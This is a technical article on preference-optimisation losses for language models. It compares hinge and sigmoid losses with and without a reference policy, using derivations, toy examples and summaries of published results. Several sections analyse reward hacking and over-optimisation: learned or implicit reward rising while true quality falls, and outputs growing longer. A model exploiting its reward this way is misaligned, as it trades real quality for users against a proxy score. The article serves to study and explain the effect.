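# Hinge and Sigmoid Preference Losses, and Reward Hacking When the Reference Policy Is Dropped

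## Preference losses, the reference policy and reward hacking

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a rater preferred. Training minimises a preference loss on these pairs, a function that falls as the model makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

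Two choices largely determine how a preference loss behaves. The first is its shape, which is how the penalty on a pair shrinks as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The usual shapes are the sigmoid, from logistic regression, and the hinge, from support vector machines. The second choice is whether to measure likelihoods against a reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, or to use them raw. A policy is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues at Google, 2023), which introduced the RSO method, compared several such losses and reported reward hacking for the one that combined a hinge with raw likelihoods.

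### Pairs, likelihoods and the Bradley-Terry model

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. In the usual notation, x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred response (w for "winner") and y_l is the other response.

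A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and gives each token a probability that depends on the text before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these numbers, so its logarithm, the sequence log-likelihood, is a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

A response's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which is above zero, so each further token can lower the sum but never raise it. If every token has probability one half, a response of 20 tokens has a log-likelihood of −13.9 and one of 40 tokens has −27.7, even if the two read equally well. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a loss without a reference policy, points out that when the preferred response is the longer one, training on summed log-likelihoods has to inflate the probability of long text to rank the pair correctly.

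Raters disagree with each other and with themselves, so a label is only noisy evidence of quality. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the noise a definite form. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a preference depends on the difference between two scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

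Suppose the rewards are 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so raters should pick the better response 73 times in 100. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same probability, so comparisons carry no information about the absolute level of the rewards. A difference of 3 raises the probability to 0.95. The basic model is a simplification because it assumes that all raters share one scale of quality. The survey by Liu and colleagues discusses what goes wrong when they do not.

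### From a penalised reward to the DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older recipe, uses the Bradley-Terry model in two steps. First a reward model, a network that turns a response into a single score, fits the labels. Then reinforcement learning tunes the policy towards high scores, with a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

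E is the average over responses drawn from the policy π, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the same responses. KL is zero when π and π_ref are the same, and it grows as the policy moves toward text that is improbable under the reference. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near responses that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

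This objective has an exact solution, in a few lines of algebra. Dividing by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move into the denominator, which gives log[π / (π_ref exp(r/β))]. That denominator need not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its sum, Z(x), to make it a proper distribution π*. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is never negative and reaches zero only at π = π*. So the best policy is

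π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

or, in words, policy ∝ reference × exp(reward/β). A response that the reference rules out stays ruled out, whatever its reward. Between two responses that the reference makes equally likely, one extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reads the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

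r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward: the score that a policy assigns to a response by making it likelier than the reference does. Z(x) would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response, but it depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley-Terry model two responses to the same prompt carry the same Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Maximum likelihood on the labels then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

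−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Training needs no reward model and no sampling from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the change of variables loses no generality if the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. Under that condition, every reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, corresponds to exactly one policy.

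In this derivation, the sigmoid comes from the Bradley-Terry assumption about raters, and the division by π_ref comes from the KL penalty. The two are algebraically independent, so either can change without changing the other.

### Four losses in two rows

The most direct measure of fit is the number of pairs that the policy puts in the wrong order. This count is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient can't guide training. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats preference losses as surrogate losses, which are smooth or at least convex substitutes for the count. Statisticians use the same method for classifiers.

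Let u be the policy's log-likelihood for the preferred response minus its log-likelihood for the other, and let u_ref be the same difference under the reference policy. Each loss is a function of a single number z, which should be large and positive. With a reference policy, z = γ(u − u_ref), where γ is a scale factor; without one, z = γu. The sigmoid loss is log(1 + exp(−z)), which equals −log σ(z), and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z). The hinge loss has zero gradient once z exceeds 1, while the gradient of the sigmoid loss shrinks as z grows but never reaches zero.

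| Shape | Reference-normalised | Reference-free |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | log(1 + exp(−γ(u − u_ref))): DPO, with γ = β | log(1 + exp(−γu)): not among RSO's losses; SimPO (2024) uses a modified form |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − γ(u − u_ref)): RSO's "hinge-norm" | max(0, 1 − γu): SLiC-HF, apart from its extra supervised term |

*SLiC-HF* (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback; Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) writes its hinge loss as max(0, δ − u), where δ is a margin in units of log-likelihood. Dividing by δ and setting γ = 1/δ gives the entry in the table, which rescales the loss without changing where it reaches zero. The supervised term raises the likelihood of a target text to keep the model near its SFT starting point without a second copy of the weights in memory.

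Losses with and without the reference can disagree on whether a single pair is correctly ordered. Suppose the preferred response is the longer one, and the reference gives it a log-likelihood of −28, against −14 for the other. After some training, the policy gives −26 and −17, so it has raised the preferred response by 2 and lowered the other by 3. With the reference in the loss, u − u_ref is −9 + 14 = 5, and at γ = 0.05, the RSO default, z is 0.25, which counts as correctly ordered. Without the reference, u is −9 and z is −0.45, which counts as wrong, even though the policy and data are the same. Dropping the reference raises the hinge loss from 0.75 to 1.45 and the sigmoid loss from 0.58 to 0.94.

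Dropping the reference policy is equivalent to using one that gives all responses equal probability, because u_ref is then zero for every pair. The chip maker Cerebras describes the reference-free option this way in a comment in its DPO implementation. Nearly all possible token strings are gibberish, so a KL penalty towards this reference would hold the policy near random text, with no pull towards the SFT model. In practice, training starts from the SFT model, and how much the lack of this pull matters depends on how far training goes.

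In the training library Twinkle, the DPO loss takes one argument for the loss shape, with options including sigmoid and hinge, and a separate yes-or-no argument for leaving out the reference policy, according to Twinkle's *DPO Loss* documentation.

### What "SLiC" refers to, and what β refers to

Much of the later literature uses the name "SLiC" for a loss that differs from the original. The original loss of Zhao and colleagues has no reference policy, whereas Tang and colleagues use "SLiC" for the hinge applied to the reference-normalised difference. They mention that the original also had a supervised component, but not that it worked on raw likelihoods. The DPO group did the same a year after its first paper. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) lists "SLiC-HF" as the hinge version of a formula that divides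 by π_ref throughout. A good score for "SLiC" in such a paper is therefore evidence about hinge-norm, not about what happens when the reference policy is dropped.

In TRL, a widely used training library, the "hinge" option is the hinge loss on normalised likelihoods. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, credits both RSO and SLiC for this loss. The same function appears as RSO in PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.loss.RSOLoss*, although most of the RSO paper is about how to sample pairs. TRL also has a "sigmoid_norm" option, where "norm" means division by the number of tokens, as in SimPO. In RSO's "sigmoid-norm", it means division by the reference likelihood, which gives DPO's loss with a free scale.

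The Greek letters are no more consistent than the names. Three of them have fixed meanings from here on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Other usage |
|---|---|---|
| β (KL strength) | weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy | τ in some statistical work |
| γ (scale) | number that multiplies the log-likelihood difference inside the loss | β in DPO, SimPO and TRL |
| δ (target margin) | difference in log-likelihood that a loss aims for; 1/γ in the hinge loss | β or δ in SLiC-HF; γ in SimPO |

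In DPO, the derivation forces γ = β. In RSO, Liu and colleagues at Google separate the two, so that β governs which responses enter the training pairs and γ is a setting of the loss. A reference-free loss has no β in this sense, even if its code names a parameter β. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives a formula for SimPO that averages the log-likelihood over tokens, multiplies by a scale, and then subtracts the margin. The margin is therefore in units of z, and dividing it by the scale converts it to a difference in average log-likelihood.

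### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Any learned reward is a proxy for true quality, so it can be subject to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In preference training, reward hacking means that the learned reward rises while true quality falls or lags behind. Over-optimisation is the stage of training after true quality peaks.

The standard picture of both comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI. Measuring the gap between a learned reward and true quality takes many true judgements, and human ones are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then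 optimised a policy against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n responses and keeping the one with the best proxy score, and tracked the gold score separately.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

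If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. If the gold score and the noise had equal variances, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy. As Gao and colleagues note, the downturn in their curves means that something beyond this kind of noise was at work, such as a proxy that is inaccurate on the unusual responses that strong optimisation produces.

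In their experiments, adding a KL penalty against the reference policy did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance from its start. It only made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a reference policy in the objective limits how far the policy moves but does not improve the gold score it reaches at a given distance, and a short run without a reference policy could do as well as a long run with one.

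*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It proves, for a stylised model of the problem, that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the reference policy. The formula also fitted the paper's experiments closely. The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units. A reference-free loss has no term that limits this divergence, so the length of training, the learning rate and the margin have to limit it indirectly.

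### Hacking without a reward model

DPO and SLiC-HF can train on human labels without a reward model, which leaves no obvious target for reward hacking. Rafailov and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper that the notion is "not well-defined" for such methods. The first DPO paper had already left over-optimisation as an open question, and suggested that a slight late dip in its dialogue results might be an example.

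There is still a learned reward, the implicit one contained in the policy's own probabilities. Training pushes it up on the pairs in the data and leaves it almost unconstrained elsewhere. In the earlier pair, the policy's log-probabilities were −26 and −17. A policy with −33 and −24 has the same difference, −9, and therefore the same loss in all four cells of the table. But both responses are now less likely than under the reference, by factors of about 150 and 22,000. Since probabilities sum to one, the probability these two responses lost has gone to others, perhaps to ones that no rater compared. The implicit reward of those responses has risen with no label to support it. According to Hugging Face, DPO in practice typically widens the margin by suppressing the dispreferred response rather than by raising the preferred one. The library logs the implicit rewards and their margin during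 training, but both can look good throughout because it computes them on the given pairs and not on what the policy now generates.

Spurious features of the data can also lead to reward hacking. GPT-4's answer about South Africa was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious than the other answer, and the label does not show which of these qualities the rater liked. If preferred answers tend to be longer across a dataset, a policy can lower its loss by writing longer answers.

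A reward model can affect training even when it is not part of the loss. In most of the RSO runs, a ranking model trained on human preferences labelled the policy's training pairs. The same model was also used to select which checkpoint to keep. Its errors can reach the policy through both the labels and the checkpoint selection, much as they would in reinforcement learning.

Detecting reward hacking requires showing that a learned score rose while a separate measure of quality did not. Poor quality alone could result from ordinary bad training. Rafailov and colleagues measured quality with GPT-4's verdicts on summaries instead of a gold reward model. They tested the sigmoid and hinge losses, both with the reference policy included, and found that win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference.

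## What each loss asks for on two or three responses

When a prompt has only two or three possible responses, a few lines of algebra give the exact policy that minimizes each of the four losses. These small cases separate two effects that are hard to tell apart in a full training run, that of the loss's shape and that of the reference policy.

### Gradient weights

For one preference pair, the gradient of all four losses has the same form:

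∇loss = −γ · w(z) · ∇u, where ∇u = ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)

The weight w(z) is σ(−z) = 1/(1 + e^z) for the sigmoid loss. For the hinge loss, it is 1 when z is below 1 and 0 when z is above 1.

The reference policy is frozen, so its likelihoods are constants and drop out of ∇u. All four losses therefore move the policy in the same direction on a given pair. The reference changes only z, and therefore how much the pair contributes to the gradient and for how long.

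On a badly misordered pair at z = −5, the sigmoid weight is 0.993 and the hinge weight is 1, so both losses give a wrong label there almost full weight. The weights differ more on pairs that are already in the right order. The sigmoid weight falls gradually, from 0.5 at z = 0 to 0.27 at z = 1, 0.05 at z = 3 and 0.007 at z = 5, whereas the hinge weight stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0.

If z grows at a rate proportional to the weight, each further unit of z under the sigmoid loss takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Optimisers such as Adam partly offset this slowdown when the weights on most pairs shrink together, because they divide gradients by their recent size.

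### One pair with many labels

Suppose many raters compare responses a and b, and a fraction p of them prefer a. Let z now be the margin of a over b. The expected loss is p·ℓ(z) + (1 − p)·ℓ(−z), where ℓ is the loss function.

For the sigmoid, setting the derivative to zero gives σ(z) = p, so z = ln(p/(1 − p)). For the hinge with p above one half, the expected loss has slope 1 − 2p between z = −1 and z = 1, which is negative, and slope 1 − p beyond z = 1, which is positive. The minimum is at z = 1 whatever p is. Dividing by γ turns both results into differences in log-likelihood, in nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm, or a factor of 2.7 in probability). At γ = 0.05 the targets are:

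| Share preferring a | Sigmoid optimum (nats) | Hinge optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 8.1 | 20 |
| 0.73 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 43.9 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 91.9 | 20 |
| 1.00 | no finite optimum | 20 or more |

With a reference policy these numbers are targets for u − u_ref, and without one they are targets for u itself.

The hinge loss discards the strength of a preference, so a near-tie among raters and near-unanimity lead to the same policy. On the near-tie, 20 nats is far too large a change, because it multiplies the relative probability by 485 million, while the sigmoid optimum multiplies it by 2.2. The sigmoid loss keeps the strength because it is strictly proper. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) defines a loss as strictly proper if only the true probability minimises its expected value.

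The last row shows the sigmoid loss's weakness. Preference datasets seldom contain many labels for one pair. For training, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) uses a version of UltraFeedback with 64,000 examples, each with an instruction and a single pair of outputs. In such data the observed p is 1 for every pair, even if a second rater would have disagreed, so the sigmoid loss can always fall further.

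Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove a version of this for DPO. They assume a finite set of pairs with labels that never conflict, and a model that can order all the pairs correctly and multiply its logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by any constant. Increasing the constant then drives every margin to infinity and the probability of each rejected response to zero. They see this as a good result because the policy ends up ranking every training pair correctly, while Tang and colleagues treat the same growth as a known failure of DPO. Both are right about the mathematics, but they disagree about whether a correct ranking justifies an unlimited departure from the reference. The reference in the loss cannot prevent the growth because it only subtracts a fixed number, u_ref, from a quantity that has no upper limit.

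### Three responses, and why the hinge can misrank

A policy assigns one log-likelihood to each response, so the differences between responses have to add up. If C is one unit above B and B is one unit above A, C is two units above A. The policy therefore cannot meet the hinge's target of exactly one unit on all three pairs.

Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, worked out the consequences for a related problem, in which each item is either positive or negative and a score should place positives above negatives. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the fraction of positive-negative pairs that the score orders correctly, with ties counting half. A surrogate loss is consistent with AUC if driving the loss to its minimum always drives the ranking error to its minimum too, given unlimited data and a free choice of scores. Gao and Zhou prove that the hinge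 loss is inconsistent with AUC, even though its optimum for any single pair has the right order. They credit an earlier, longer proof to Uematsu and Lee, whose result Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) also cite in *Ranking with Abstention*.

Their three-item counterexample also applies to three responses. Suppose raters prefer B to A 60% of the time, C to B 70% of the time and C to A about 78% of the time, and that each pair appears equally often. These preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5).

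If a policy puts A and B level and C one unit higher, raising B and C together by a small amount ε lowers the loss on the A–B pair by (0.6 − 0.4)ε = 0.2ε. The A–C pair was already at its target, so the 22% of raters who prefer A to C add 0.22ε to the loss. The total loss rises by 0.02ε, so the hinge's optimum leaves A and B tied, with a total expected loss of 2.04, compared with 2.07 for the correct order in steps of one unit. With a reference policy in the loss, the tie means that A and B keep the odds they had under the reference.

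The sigmoid loss avoids this conflict because its target for each pair is the log-odds of the preference. Under Bradley-Terry the log-odds add up (0.41 + 0.85 = 1.25), so one set of scores is optimal for all pairs at once. Gao and Zhou also show that, when training is incomplete, the ranking error exceeds its minimum by at most 2√e, where e is the excess sigmoid loss. An excess loss below 0.0025 therefore keeps the extra error below 0.1. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) derives related bounds for losses on single items, including the logistic and the squared hinge.

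The hinge is inconsistent because of its corner at z = 1. Gao and Zhou show that any convex, differentiable, non-increasing loss with a negative slope at zero is consistent, so squaring the hinge or rounding its corner, however slightly, makes it consistent. The plain hinge is consistent when labels contain no noise.

### What carries over to language models

The additivity of scores and the Bradley-Terry structure both carry over fully, with or without a reference. Tang and colleagues prove that their losses recover the sign of each preference if the model can score each pair independently. They conjecture that this result partly holds when the model gives each response a single score and Bradley-Terry is roughly true. The three responses above satisfy Bradley-Terry exactly, but the hinge loss still gives two of them the same score.

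The assumption of repeated comparisons mostly fails. With one pair per prompt and one label per pair, no three responses are all compared with each other, and a large enough model can fit the labels as if they had no noise. Training with the hinge loss can then order every training pair as labelled, even when the label is wrong. Something like the tie can still return through generalisation, when similar responses to different prompts have conflicting labels.

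The assumption that a model can choose its scores freely is also doubtful for a neural network. Mohri and Zhong assume a class of models in which, for some pair of responses, every model gives nearly equal scores, as might happen with near-synonyms. A model that scores everything zero then has almost the lowest achievable loss on that pair, yet may count as misranking it. From this they prove that no continuous surrogate of the standard kind has a useful guarantee for such a class, so the sigmoid no longer has a provable advantage over the hinge. The result is a worst case, though, and confusing two near-synonyms does little harm. It is also in tension with their result for finite data, which lets the model stretch its scores without limit. A real language model lies somewhere between the two assumptions. The sigmoid therefore keeps a fairly narrow advantage, on data with noisy and overlapping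 comparisons.

### The reference as a margin for each pair

With a target margin δ = 1/γ, the hinge loss on a pair reaches zero when

- u ≥ δ + u_ref, with the reference policy in the loss
- u ≥ δ, without it

The reference thus acts as an extra margin, set pair by pair. Training normally starts from the reference policy, where u = u_ref, so the normalised loss requires the same shift of δ on every pair, and the reference-free loss requires a shift of δ − u_ref. For δ = 20:

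| Reference log-likelihood of preferred response | Of other response | Shift with reference | Shift without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −30 | 20 | 30 |
| −30 | −40 | 20 | 10 |

If the reference gives the preferred response a log-probability at least 20 nats higher than the other response's, the reference-free hinge has no gradient on that pair from the first step. Its training signal therefore comes disproportionately from pairs in which the reference assigns the preferred response the lower probability. The sigmoid loss also gives these pairs more weight, but the effect is weaker. At γ = 0.05, its starting weights for the two rows are 0.62 and 0.38 without the reference, and 0.5 for both with it.

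Longer responses usually have lower likelihood. Twenty extra tokens, each with a probability of one half, lower the log-likelihood by 13.9 nats. The reference-free hinge then requires a shift of 33.9 nats if the longer response is preferred, and 6.1 if the shorter one is. If raters are indifferent to length, so that the longer response wins exactly half the time, the normalised loss pushes equally hard in both directions. The reference-free loss keeps pushing towards longer responses well after it has stopped pushing towards shorter ones, and this imbalance ends only when short responses have no likelihood advantage left. Length pressure can therefore arise from this loss without any bias in the labels.

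In the Yale-led study, an SFT version of Mistral 7B gave the preferred response the higher likelihood in only 43.5% of UltraFeedback validation pairs, so a reference-free loss starts with the preferred response ranked lower on most pairs.

The same algebra means that a loss that keeps the reference can be small even when the rejected response is more likely than the preferred one. If u_ref is −30, the normalised hinge loss is already zero at u = −10, where the rejected response is still far more likely. The same Mistral model, trained using DPO with β = 0.1, ordered 71.8% of validation pairs correctly by implicit reward but only 49.5% by raw likelihood. Lowering β to 0.01 raised the raw-likelihood figure to 60.5%.

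In the blog post *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho makes this point with a hinge version of DPO in which the reference term has its own coefficient. Setting that coefficient to zero gives a reference-free loss, and intermediate values give a mixture. Cho's hinge has no constant margin, so when training starts at the reference with equal coefficients, the loss is zero and training has almost no effect. At z = 0, the original DPO (sigmoid) loss is 0.69 and its weight is half the maximum, so Cho is mistaken in suggesting that it would also start very close to zero. RSO's normalised hinge starts at 1 with full weight.

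It is less clear how much the per-pair margin varies in practice. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* tracked u_ref while training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO and found that it stayed in a fairly narrow range, which would allow a fixed margin such as SimPO's to replace it. But the plotted values are batch averages, which hide differences between pairs. The paper also suggests that the reference sets smaller margins for easy examples and larger ones for hard examples. If "easy" means that the reference already ranks the pair correctly, the formula instead gives easy examples the larger margins.

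### Dropping the reference means a uniform reference

Under Bradley-Terry labels, the optimum of the reference-free sigmoid loss follows from the single-pair result. Raters prefer a to b with probability p = σ(r(a) − r(b)), so ln(p/(1 − p)) = r(a) − r(b), and the optimum for the pair is

γ [log π(a) − log π(b)] = r(a) − r(b)

Both sides are differences of one number per response, so a single policy can satisfy this equation for every pair at once. It says that log π(y) − r(y)/γ is the same for all responses. Calling that constant −log Z and requiring the probabilities to sum to one gives

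π(y) = exp(r(y)/γ) / Z, with Z = Σ_y exp(r(y)/γ)

If the loss includes the reference policy, the same steps give π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/γ), the DPO solution. The two solutions agree if and only if π_ref is uniform.

This policy also maximises E[r] + γH(π), where the entropy H(π) is the average of −log π and measures how spread out the policy is. For N possible responses, H(π) equals log N minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so rewarding entropy is the same as penalising that divergence. Liu and colleagues at Yale and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* both prove this link to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The second paper notes that SimPO's length normalisation and margin are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another method that replaces the reference with a uniform prior and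 adds an SFT term on the preferred responses.

A uniform reference is harmless enough for three responses but extreme for text, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each additional token multiplies the number of possible strings by 50,000. The optimum therefore puts most of its probability on the longest strings allowed, unless the reward falls by at least γ ln 50,000, or about 10.8γ, for every extra token. No realistic set of comparisons could establish rewards that low for all the gibberish strings.

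The Yale-led study tested the reference-free sigmoid loss on Mistral without length normalisation or an SFT term. It used the best scale for each method and scored the results with AlpacaEval 2. In that benchmark, GPT-4 compares the model's answers with its own, and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

| Model | Score | Pairs in right order by likelihood | Average output length | Best scale |
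|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205.0 | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359.4 | 0.01 |
| Reference-free sigmoid | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744.5 | 100 |

Dropping the reference improved the ordering of pairs, which is what the loss measures, but lowered the score and doubled the length of the outputs. SLiC-HF's outputs grew longer too. Keeping the reference does not fully prevent this. DPO's outputs were longer than the SFT model's, and a smaller β generally lengthened them further. In both cases, training had made the end-of-response token less likely.

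At the best scale, 100, the sigmoid weight drops from over 99% to under 1% of its maximum between u = −0.05 and u = 0.05, so the loss behaves like a hinge with almost no margin. Response length doubled even though the loss gave each pair almost no weight once its order was right. The theoretical optimum, exp(r/100)/Z, is close to random text, but the trained model clearly beat the SFT model, so training must have ended very far from the optimum. These results come from a single comparison on one 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the only judge.

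*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* tried the uniform-reference objective directly, using reinforcement learning against a reward model on Reddit summaries. It replaced the KL penalty with a length-normalised entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the KL penalty worked well, Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all over-optimised. The 2.8-billion model still over-optimised at a twentieth of that rate, and never beat its SFT starting point. The 1-billion model trained stably at 10⁻⁷, but did about as well at that rate without the entropy bonus. The paper's explanation, which fits the algebra, is that a KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back, while an entropy bonus gives a response more reward the less likely it is under the policy. Each setting had only one run, so the odd pattern across model sizes may be chance.

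### Three responses and a wrong reward

A small example shows how dropping the reference policy can lead to reward hacking. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. Their learned rewards are 1, 0 and 2, and their true qualities are 1, 0 and −3. The learned reward matches the true quality for the two common responses but is far too high for the rare one, because a reward model has the least data on rare responses.

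With β = γ = 1 and the reference in the loss, the optimal policy is proportional to 0.6e, 0.399 and 0.001e², or 1.631, 0.399 and 0.007. Without the reference it is proportional to e, 1 and e², or 2.718, 1 and 7.389. After normalisation:

| Policy | Probabilities | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.600, 0.399, 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| With reference, β = 1 | 0.801, 0.196, 0.004 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
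| Without reference, γ = 1 | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 | 1.58 | −1.75 |
| With reference, β = 0.1 | 0.027, 0.000, 0.973 | 1.97 | −2.89 |

Learned reward and true quality rise together when training uses the reference policy with β = 1, but dropping the reference makes the learned reward rise more while true quality collapses.

The last row shows that the reference protects against the bad response only if β is large enough. The reference makes the bad response 600 times less likely than the best one, but a one-unit advantage in learned reward outweighs that when β is below about 0.16, because exp(1/β) then exceeds 600. A small β with a reference can do more damage than a larger β without one.

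In the β = γ = 1 rows, the hinge and sigmoid losses have the same optimum if the labels follow Bradley-Terry with the learned reward and all three pairs are equally frequent, because neighbouring rewards happen to differ by exactly the hinge's target. The entire fall in quality in these rows therefore comes from dropping the reference. The shape of the loss matters if the labels are deterministic, so that the response with the higher learned reward always wins. The sigmoid loss then pushes the probability of the bad response towards one with or without the reference, whereas the hinge loss is already zero at the policies in the table. Tang and colleagues also found this contrast in a bandit problem.

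### Coverage, starting point and stopping

The example assumes full coverage, where raters compare every response with every other. In practice, only about two in a thousand pairs sampled from this reference policy would contain the third response, so its learned reward would come from generalisation or from a reward model that labels the pairs.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy experiment with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appear in any pair. Yan and colleagues trained a small neural network with DPO, so the reference was in the loss. The preferred responses gained probability at first and later lost it, while the two unseen responses gained. The paper explains this by the gradients with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. As the rejected response becomes rare, its gradient grows without limit relative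 to the preferred one's. This imbalance is partly an effect of using probabilities, since the gradients with respect to log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. If each response had its own adjustable logit, unseen responses would lose probability once the preferred response was the likelier of the pair. The later shift to unseen responses therefore requires shared parameters, through which lowering a rejected response's probability also lowers that of similar preferred ones. The paper also mentions this overlap, which is extensive in real language models.

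The example also assumes training to the optimum, but real runs stop well short of it. The reference-free hinge would have to raise the bad response's log-probability by 7.4 nats relative to the best one's, 6.4 to make the two equally likely and 1 for the margin. If a run stops after 2 nats, the bad response stays below 1% and true quality hardly changes. Starting at the SFT model and stopping early therefore anchors the policy even when the loss contains no reference, but less dependably than a reference term would, because the effect weakens with every further step.

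Cho suspects that DPO owes its success more to luck, tuning and early stopping than to its derivation, though the post offers no experiment to support this. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* concludes that when training on a fixed dataset, a reference policy is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimisation, and that stability depends on how learning rate, margin and model capacity interact. Low learning rates cannot fully explain SimPO's good results, since one of its Llama 3 configurations uses a higher learning rate than DPO.

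## SLiC-HF: hinge loss on raw likelihoods

Zhao and colleagues published SLiC-HF in May 2023, the same month in which the first DPO paper appeared. They wanted a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning, and their loss for one training example has two terms:

max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y_target | x)

The first term is the reference-free hinge, and the second is the ordinary SFT cross-entropy loss on some target text, weighted by λ. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the hinge reaches zero once the preferred response is 2.7 times as likely as the other. This is a margin of 1 nat, compared with 20 nats at RSO's default scale. With such a small margin, the shift that training must produce on a pair, δ − u_ref, depends mostly on how the SFT model already ranks the two responses.

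### Cross-entropy in place of a KL penalty

The established method for the same task came from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). It used RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and subtracted the KL penalty, β log(π/π_ref), from the reward of each sampled summary.

PPO training usually holds four models of similar size in memory: the policy, the SFT model, the reward model and a value network that predicts the final reward from partial text. SLiC-HF holds only the policy, because the cross-entropy term replaces the KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues note that a KL term performed similarly in earlier work.

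The memory argument is weaker for a fixed set of pairs than for PPO. A reference-normalised loss needs only two numbers per pair from the reference policy, and a single pass before training can compute and store them. SLiC-HF's ranking labels also come from a pass before training. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), a method for machine translation, still drops the reference to save memory and processing time, and adds an SFT term on the preferred responses.

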